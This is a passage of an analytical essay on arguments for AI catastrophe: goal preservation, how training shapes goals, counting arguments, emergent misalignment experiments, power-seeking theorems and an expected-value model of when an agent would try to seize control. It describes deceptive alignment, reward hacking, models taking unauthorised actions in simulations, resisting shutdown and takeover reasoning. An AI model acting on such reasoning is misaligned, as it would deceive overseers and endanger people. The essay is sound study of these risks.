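Her decision shows that intelligent agents don't always keep all their goals, but not that they abandon goals by a standard outside their own values. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to be the kind of person who cares for someone else, or to experience being a parent, either of which would involve a change in her goals. She would probably refuse a pill that made her stop loving the child, even if it promised her an easier life.

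Häggström suspects that human flexibility about goals often comes from confusion. We don't know exactly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. A paperclip maximiser would know what it wanted. He thinks the closest human equivalent is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Addiction shows that a strong desire can direct a person's planning for years, but many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and a pure paperclip maximiser would have no such regret.

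Häggström admits a circularity in this picture. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". But this answer assumes that an agent can have a final goal that its own reasoning will not change, which is what the moral realist denies.

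The argument for goal preservation is therefore best understood as conditional. If an agent makes every choice according to its current final goal, it will normally protect that goal. A system with many competing tendencies might behave more like a person, and reflection might change it a great deal.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a range of possibilities between fixed goals and convergence on a single moral truth. A reflective agent's goal might drift until it reached one of several resting points, as a marble on uneven ground rolls into one of the hollows. Developers could then influence the final goal by choosing the initial one, even if they could not choose the final goal directly.

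### Totschnig on goals and understanding

Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI could change its final goal by itself. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but philosophers, following Kant, usually mean the capacity to "give oneself the law" by deciding what one's goal will be. Totschnig thinks a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense because its goal would depend on its understanding of the world.

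One of Totschnig's arguments is that the agent has to interpret its goal. In an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a machine that makes paperclips has used up all the paper in the world and everyone who might have clipped it. The bent wires it makes might no longer count as paperclips, and a machine that decided they didn't would have a reason to stop before that point. Totschnig replies that specifying an exact alloy and shape would not avoid the question, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. For example, nobody today would know how to carry out an order to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

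Häggström discusses related difficulties in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). One comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks whether a goal stated in human terms would still be well defined for a machine that understood fundamental physics. Bostrom allows for such cases in a footnote, saying that an agent may have to translate its goal when its basic picture of the world changes.

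This part of Totschnig's argument is convincing, but it implies that a superintelligence would be less predictable, not more moral. A superintelligence that reinterpreted its paperclip goal might spare paper but still fail to spare people. It could also reinterpret a goal that we liked, such as serving humanity.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would drop a goal it found groundless. He thinks humans sometimes do this. For example, a woman who has given years to a political cause may devote the rest of her life to her family because she now sees the source of value differently. He denies that such changes always come from confusion. He expects a general AI to change its original goal regardless of whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution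 or the agent's own will.

This argument assumes most of what is in dispute. A machine could understand what people mean by a groundless goal without needing grounds for its own. And if the goal of making paperclips needs another value to justify it, so does that value, and the chain has to end with something the agent simply cares about. Bostrom could call that its final goal and repeat his argument for goal preservation. Dung similarly suggests that human final goals may be more like the basic drives for food and oxygen, which people do not give up after reflection.

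Totschnig could answer that a real agent need not contain any such fixed point. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to him from a computer scientist's perspective, distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity that AI researchers often call a goal from goals in a more abstract sense. A system's abstract goals could still be open to change even if it had such a quantity, so evidence that engineers had fixed the quantity would not show that they had fixed those goals.

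Totschnig thinks that both the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of keeping a superintelligence under our control are unfounded. If he is right, careful design would offer less protection than many supporters of the argument hope.

### What moral truth might require

Even a superintelligence that discovered moral truths and acted on them would be safe for humans only if those truths favoured our survival. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view. They add that if extinction were best, it would be odd to call it a risk.

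Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the word would still seem right to most people. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. A perfectly moral machine would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would take us apart, and it could defend its reasons better than we could argue against them.

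Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine would devote almost the whole accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to pleasure but leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals. To get that compromise, people would have to build a machine that accepted less than morality demanded, which would be impossible if every mind that understood moral truth were compelled to act on it.

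## Which goals trained AI systems are likely to have

The companies that train the most capable AI systems want products that people will pay for, and they work hard to make those products helpful and harmless. Premise 4 is that superhuman agents may well end up with goals that conflict with human interests despite these efforts. Whether that is true depends on how reliably training produces the goals that developers want.

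Premise 4 is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a precise probability. Training has repeatedly given AI systems tendencies that nobody wanted, though they mostly resemble human vices or a fixation on scoring well rather than goals picked at random from all possible goals. The popular argument that nearly all possible goals would be bad for us is therefore a poor guide to the goals that training will produce.

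### How training shapes behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn facts, writing styles, and what people approve of and condemn, and it learns to continue ransom notes as well as sermons.

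In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs. Developers choose the texts and the scores, but no one writes a goal directly into the model at either stage.

*Reward misspecification* occurs when the reward measures something other than what the developers want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a 2017 example in which an agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

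*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the score is right, because a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. More careful scoring would not have helped, since the program had collected the coin every time it was rewarded.

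*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why misgeneralisation might matter more in capable systems. A model that must cope with many different situations may do better by planning than by memorising an answer to each one. If it learns to plan, it has an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its developers scored because the two only have to agree on the training data.

### The analogy with evolution

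In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training normally produces such mismatches, giving AI systems goals their designers did not choose. They compare training with natural selection. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but few people want descendants above all else. People want things that used to lead to descendants. For example, a taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce and full of energy, but people now satisfy it with sucralose, which provides almost no energy.

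The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair for the book's largest claim, that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods would have alien preferences and kill everyone while pursuing them, because no one can yet examine a superintelligence. But researchers can partly test the claim about training methods by checking whether those methods give current systems tendencies that nobody chose.

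Evolution shows that a process that selects for results can produce minds that want something else. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen in AI, because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model and retrain it if it behaves badly. Gradient descent also directly adjusts the parameters that produce each answer, whereas natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, through genes.

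How badly evolution failed is also debatable. Most parents love their children and make great sacrifices for them. But South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022, far below the 2.1 or so that would keep its population steady. Effective contraception gave people an option their distant ancestors never had, and the difference between wanting sex and wanting children, which had mattered little before, became important. The most worrying part of the analogy is that a superintelligence would also have options that no system had during training.

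### Counting goals

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that an AI might not want what its developers trained it to want "because there are many ways to perform well in training." This idea often leads to the *counting argument* that an AI system's goal is like a random draw and will therefore probably be bad for us.

The number of goals is not enough to support this conclusion. The probability of a bad goal is

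P(bad) = Σ p(*g*), added up over all bad goals *g*

where p(*g*) is the probability that training produces the goal *g*. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only one is good for us. If training were equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of the good one would be one in a million. If training were three million times as likely to produce the good goal as any particular bad one, the chance would be 75 per cent. The count is the same in both cases.

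A factor of three million may sound far-fetched, but training routinely does much better than that. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a neural network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained only 992 problems. The number of ways to answer every problem that agree with the training set is

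19,999<sup>100,000,000 − 992</sup>

which has more than 430 million digits. A rule picked at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 of the unseen problems right. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorise its 992 examples and fail at nearly everything else. In fact, networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen before.

Training can also reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein and his colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks got less than 53 per cent of the new examples right, when guessing would get 50 per cent. Ordinary training, which started with nothing to steer it away from such solutions, produced a network that got 98.5 per cent right.

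Defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than behaviours, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. A simple rule like addition leaves more parameters free to take any value than a memorised table of answers does, so more settings produce it. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks will generalise.

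This repair makes the argument depend on which goals are simple for a neural network. One commenter suggests that the simplest possible goal might be something like "blackness", which would be terrible for us. But a model trained on billions of human documents may already represent helpfulness compactly, which could make helpfulness a simple goal for that model. Nobody understands training well enough to settle this by counting possible goals.

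The same commenter has a better reply to the parody. A wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, so the examples can rule it out. But an agent that understood its situation might behave well in training whatever its final goal was, to keep its developers from changing it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls this *deceptive alignment*. Good behaviour would then be much weaker evidence of a good goal than correct sums are of a correct rule. The reply is sound, but it assumes that the agent already has a lasting goal of its own, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. The commenter also doubts that this describes today's language models well.

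The evidence from simpler systems is more encouraging. Another commenter points out that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the program that had run to the right learned to look for the coin instead, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those games. Language models likewise follow instructions in many languages even if they learned to do so from English examples. The commenter accepts that superintelligence could still be deadly for other reasons.

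### What "at random" means

The deeper problem with counting is that there is more than one way to choose at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. Now draw a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose it:

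- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the probability is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no answer without knowing how the chord is chosen. Likewise, the chance that a "random" goal is friendly depends on how the goal is chosen. One commenter on the post objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing, unless the method was designed to favor them. The author replies that most DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, but natural selection produces legs quite reliably. We don't know how hard it is to create a training process that produces concern for humans as reliably.

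The commenter considers training as well as the count. He gives a random superintelligent network astronomically small odds of being friendly, but raises them to about 20 per cent for one built on a pretrained model and about 50 per cent after further training. He made these numbers up for illustration, but they show that the original count contributes little to his final estimate.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to analyze the problem with more mathematical rigor. It treats each test that developers can set as a *proxy* for what they want, and asks how many proxies a system must learn from before it will also do well on the ones it hasn't seen. For example, a model that has learned to be honest about medicine and law might or might not be honest about money. The framework can provide guarantees only under assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies are related, and those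 assumptions would be the main point of dispute for an agent with the power to take over.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that AI systems will spontaneously learn to scheme against us at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody can't support so low a figure, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. They do offer other reasons, such as evidence that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle clues. But premise 4 doesn't require scheming, since an AI system can pursue a bad objective openly, as the tomato agent did.

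### Values learned from text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge, because nearly all the text they are trained on conveys those values. His simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". People who write for the public nearly always condemn murder, so a model trained on their writing will very probably continue with a word like "wrong". He says that if someone asked such a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, its answer would cover machines and materials but would never suggest using human flesh.

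Heylighen also thinks that a superintelligence without such values could not work. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. If a game lasts about 60 turns, as Heylighen assumes, there are about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves to consider. There are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system must ignore almost every option. Heylighen thinks that it uses values to pick out the few relevant ones, and that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to list every possible obstacle, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and would never finish.

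Chess programs refute the strong form of this argument, even though Heylighen uses chess as an example. They beat every human without examining every possible game, and they pursue only a win. They have learned to judge which positions are promising, and this judgment involves no concern for anyone's welfare. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which actions tend to produce paperclips. Heylighen has shown that an intelligent agent needs some way to judge relevance, but not that this must include human ethics.

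Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that only human writing contains enough experience to guide an agent through the real one. That may be true of the first highly capable systems. But a system trained by reinforcement learning also learns from its own experience, and what it learns depends on how its actions are scored. He himself warns that forcing a language model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

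He also worries less about domination than about flattery. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, he argues, but developers select AI systems for being useful to people, which makes them submissive. He fears that a chatbot could encourage a user's delusions because agreement pleases people. This would be a case of reward misspecification, with approval in place of the visible tomatoes. It is much less dramatic than a takeover, but it shows that selecting for usefulness doesn't ensure that a system acts in its users' interests.

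The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a related case in 2023 about *language agents*, programs that use a language model to reason and that store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Developers can tell such an agent what they want in English, without reducing it to a formula that leaves something out. Thorstad reports their point that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

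Thorstad tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using an example from Russell. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

### Knowing values and acting on them

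The conversation shows that GPT-4o knew Russell's objection, but it gave up nothing by refusing in conversation. A job applicant who says she would never steal from the till shows that she knows what employers want to hear. She may also be honest, but the employer will learn more from how she behaves when she is alone with the money.

Whether an AI system acts on the values it knows depends on what else it has learned. Later training makes it much more likely to follow some of the patterns it picked up from human writing than others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope is best founded for an agent that simply follows written instructions with a well-behaved model's help. It is less well founded if developers also train the agent on long tasks by rewarding success, because the agent might then learn tendencies that its instructions don't mention.

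The best evidence that a model can know what is right without acting on it comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's behaviour with a small amount of extra training. So little training could hardly erase everything the model has learned about right and wrong. If the model then starts to recommend crimes, something other than its knowledge of ethics had kept it from doing so before.

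### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example paired a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for. The examples contained nothing about ethics or humanity, but the fine-tuned model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. On a selected set of these questions it did so about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

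*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the same kind of insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant in general.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model, trained only to give bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme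 and counterfeiting money when a user needed money quickly.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples of bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Rewards for bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Insecure code, then harmless examples | No misalignment after 200 harmless examples |

Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The result for rewards is especially informative because a reward, being just a number, conveys far less detail than an example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

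They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The one with the strongest effect represented what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The written reasoning of some models included references to playing a "bad boy" character.

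Later work suggests that the effect occurs in models from more than one company. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in four models, using three sets of training data. Between 16.67 and 35 per cent of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the data, while fine-tuning on good examples rarely produced misaligned answers. In every model, the harmful training strengthened features linked to manipulation, mockery and role-play.

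Bad training data may also be hard to recognise. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, although a person reading them would see nothing wrong.

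These results count against both the idea that training gives models random goals and Heylighen's suggestion that models securely absorb human values. A random draw from all possible goals would not so often produce a cartoon villain with human vices, and a model with secure human values would not become one after learning to give bad advice about cars. Human writing contains villains as well as decent people, and training seems to affect which of them a model resembles.

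The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. The researchers deliberately used harmful examples. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reassuringly, 200 harmless examples were also enough to undo the damage. This suggests that the model's good tendencies were still there, but also that neither its good nor its bad tendencies were very deeply fixed.

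### Do language models have stable preferences?

A model that sometimes plays a villain doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for more stable preferences by repeatedly asking language models to choose between two outcomes and checking whether the answers were consistent or implied circular preferences.

They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

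P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. If A has an average value of 1, B has an average value of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A about 92 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger and more capable models better, and those models' preferences contained fewer cycles.

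Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the model would act on such a preference, it is misaligned in a way that ordinary conversations might never reveal.

Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers to one kind of question, but this falls well short of showing that the models pursue final goals. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences language models express can change a lot with the question's format. Heylighen expects this kind of instability because a model learns from people with conflicting values and its answers depend on the conversation so far. A forced choice also produces an answer even if the model has no settled view, much as a person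 who must say whether seven is nicer than nine will pick one.

### Agents in simulations

Tests of what models do bear more directly on premise 4 than tests of what they say. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on recent models from six developers, including its own Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company distinguishes *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which it acts on motivations of its own. Harmful compliance is dangerous, but the user supplies the bad goal, so only agentic misalignment is direct evidence for premise 4.

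Anthropic's researchers were looking for serious failures. Such simulations can show that a model is capable of acting badly, but the share of bad outcomes in them is not an estimate of how often the model would act badly in ordinary work.

Reinforcement learning on flawed tasks may be one cause of these failures. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that a model that had learned to cheat for reward later took unauthorised actions in simulations, including one based on the Hugging Face incident, while the version without that training never did. The paper tentatively concludes that rewarding such cheating may have contributed to the real incidents of 2026. If so, the agents involved had learned to pursue a score, much like the tomato agent.

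### From current models to a superintelligence

Evidence from current models is most useful for testing general claims about training, such as the claim that a model which understands human values will reliably act on them. One clear counterexample refutes such a claim, but it doesn't show how likely a particular superintelligence would be to have bad goals.

Greater capability could lower that probability. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems meet a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the standard examples involve very simple programs. A program that has only played one game may confuse the coin with the end of the level, but any current language model could explain the difference. Better understanding removes mistakes of this kind, but it gives less protection against a system that understands what its developers wanted and has learned to pursue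 something else.

The most important situation to test, one in which an AI system could take control of the world, is also the hardest to test. No current model has been in that position, so no one has observed how a trained system behaves in it. Developers can simulate the opportunity, but a deceptively aligned superintelligence might recognise the simulation and behave well until the opportunity was real.

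Researchers would need evidence beyond a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature sometimes became active before a model's answers to their 44 questions showed any misalignment, so examining internal activity can give an earlier warning than reading answers. But they knew what kind of misalignment they were looking for and had misaligned models to compare with normal ones. Researchers studying a superintelligence might have neither advantage.

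## Why goals indifferent to humans could lead to catastrophe

A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would not be hostile to humans. According to premise 5, it would still kill or permanently disempower us, because it could calculate more digits by using the land, metal and electricity that we need.

The danger is serious if an agent always wants more and has a good chance of taking control. But many agents with bad goals might not be like this, because some goals are easy to satisfy, and some misaligned agents might still care enough about people to leave us in charge. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for some bad goals and false for others, and nobody has proved that the dangerous goals are typical.

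### Five instrumental goals

Bostrom names five instrumental goals that he expects many intelligent agents to pursue, even if their final goals are very different. Each has exceptions:

- *Self-preservation*: An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by staying in existence. It need not value survival for its own sake, and it has no such reason if its goal will be complete by tonight.
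- *Goal preservation*: An agent usually has a reason to protect its final goal, though it may sometimes gain by changing it.
- *Cognitive enhancement*: Better reasoning and more information usually improve decisions. But they cost time and energy, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need them. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a rock to settle on, and then digests part of its own brain.
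- *Better technology*: An agent gains from more efficient ways of turning materials into what it wants, if they are worth their cost to that particular agent. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have understood their own interests perfectly well.
- *Resources*: With good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. But an agent may be unable to gather them cheaply, or equally powerful rivals may already have taken them.

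Bostrom thinks the exception for resources would rarely apply to a superintelligence without rivals. Once it could build spacecraft that copied themselves, a single launch would start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Extra resources would then be worth having even if the agent hardly needed them. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for it and computers to work out how best to run it.

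A modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips and has already made them. It can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Suppose the first check leaves a 1 per cent chance of a mistake and each further check cuts that chance by 90 per cent. The benefit of another check shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the agent would go on checking, and gathering resources for more checks, unless it had something better to do.

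Bostrom's example assumes that gathering resources has no relevant downside for the agent. If each check reduced the agent's utility by a thousandth of what success was worth, the agent would stop once the chance of a mistake was small enough. Even a slight preference for saving electricity might therefore keep it harmless. The example shows that a limited goal can lead an agent to seek resources without limit, but not that limited goals usually do.

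An agent with one of these instrumental goals may be useful to people for a long time. The pi machine might do excellent work for us while we supplied its electricity. But Bostrom writes that if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". We would be in its way because we use resources it could use, and because we might switch it off.

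### Wanting power and wanting that much power

Thorstad objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Power is useful*: It would help agents with many different final goals.
- *Power is pursued*: Many intelligent agents would probably try to get it.
- *Power is pursued to a catastrophic degree*: Many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

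More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence, but few would commit a serious crime to get them, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

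Premise 5 depends on the claim about a catastrophic degree of power. Its supporters often reason that AI systems will be misaligned and that misaligned systems will seek such power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. A catastrophe would require much worse misalignment, such as a system that gave far too little weight to our disempowerment, or valued something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh our loss. He says no known case of a system learning the wrong goal is nearly this severe.

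Thorstad's concern for others is much of what stops him from robbing the bank, so the bank example is less reassuring about an agent that is indifferent to people. But his objection is that no one has shown such agents are likely, and he doesn't deny that one could be dangerous.

His objection therefore applies to premises 4 and 5 together. If premise 4 means only that AI agents may have somewhat undesirable goals, current evidence supports it fairly well, but premise 5 does not follow. If premise 4 means that AI agents may not care whether we survive, premise 5 becomes much more plausible, but experiments on today's models support premise 4 less well.

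### What Turner and his colleagues proved

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. The best-known result is from 2021, by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, and Thorstad explains it in detail. They describe a world as a finite set of states. An agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each, and every step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. The power that an agent has in state *s* is

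Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is its reward for already being in *s*. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction keeps the result finite when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as the present. An agent therefore has more power in a state from which it could do well at many different goals.

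Turner and his colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in one of its two corners. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two corners. In four of them, the best reward is in a corner, so a patient agent would enter the room. If the room had 99 corners and every place had a different reward, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the possible assignments.

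The proof assumes an agent that chooses perfectly, and it does not mention humans. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that agents that cared about the distant future would also gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they did not prove it. Thorstad says that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. The theorem may help explain why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but it does not explain why an agent would be dangerous in the first place.

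He also uses the theorem's own reasoning against it. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent could never leave, where it did only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had enough states, most ways of assigning rewards would favour going there. Either this trick would work, and the danger would be easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, and their number would be a poor guide to what it will do. In the second case, the number of corners in the room would be a poor guide for the same reason.

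Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to shuffle rewards doesn't show which goals an AI is likely to have. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. That doesn't make the person likely to commit a crime, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling. Likewise, the theorem's counting argument would be a good guide to real AI systems only if training produced the shuffled goals about as often as the intended ones.

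### Gallow's objection and Tarsney's reply

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close some options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. That loss probably wouldn't matter to a paperclip maximiser. But the claim that intelligent agents will seek power was supposed to hold for agents whose goals we don't know, and some of those might have uses for a thriving humanity.

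Gallow also warns against making the claim that every agent would benefit from power true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, the claim is true, but it does not help us predict whether an AI system would take over a power station.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the claim. He imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, always choosing the option with the highest expected value. We know nothing about its final goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so any assignment of values to the outcomes is as likely as one that distributes the same values among them differently.

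Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one position offers an agent every option that another does and more, as when a traveller who could only take the bus is also given the use of a car. He proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If that position lets the agent do better than the narrower one would, whatever its goals are, the agent will choose it with probability 1. He thinks extra money, energy or computing power may come close to meeting this condition.

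These results give some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information never takes an option away, because the agent can ignore it.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a case like this one, in which an agent must choose between two devices and there are four possible outcomes. A *shield* lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A *lever* lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the others. The table shows the best expected value each device gives two agents that value every outcome at either 0 or 1.

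| Agent | With the shield | With the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and likes the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the shield and one that is hard to please would choose the lever, so someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals could not predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

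The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for the agent, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of near-total control than in agents surrounded by strong rivals. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible if premise 2 is true in the strong form that AI agents have a good chance of taking control.

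Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. He illustrates the second point with friends ordering a pizza, who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping someone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order. But if agents want different things and won't give way, an agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

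### When seizing control is worth the risk

Tarsney suggests that the most useful thing to know is how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it worse off. That likelihood depends on how much the agent values success.

Suppose an AI agent can either cooperate with people and be certain of getting 1 unit of whatever it wants, or try to seize control, with a 1% chance of getting 1,000 units and otherwise nothing. If its goal is *linear*, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, trying to seize control has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This is ten times the value of cooperating, so the agent tries to seize control even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

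Now suppose the agent has no use for more than 2 units. Success is then worth only 2, so the attempt has an expected value of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the agent cooperates even if it doesn't care about people at all.

Concern for people can also reverse the choice. Suppose the agent's goal is linear, but it subtracts *h* units for the harm that a successful takeover would do to humans. The attempt is then worth 0.01 × (1,000 − *h*), which is less than 1 when *h* exceeds 900. The table also includes a case in which the probability of success has risen to 60 per cent.

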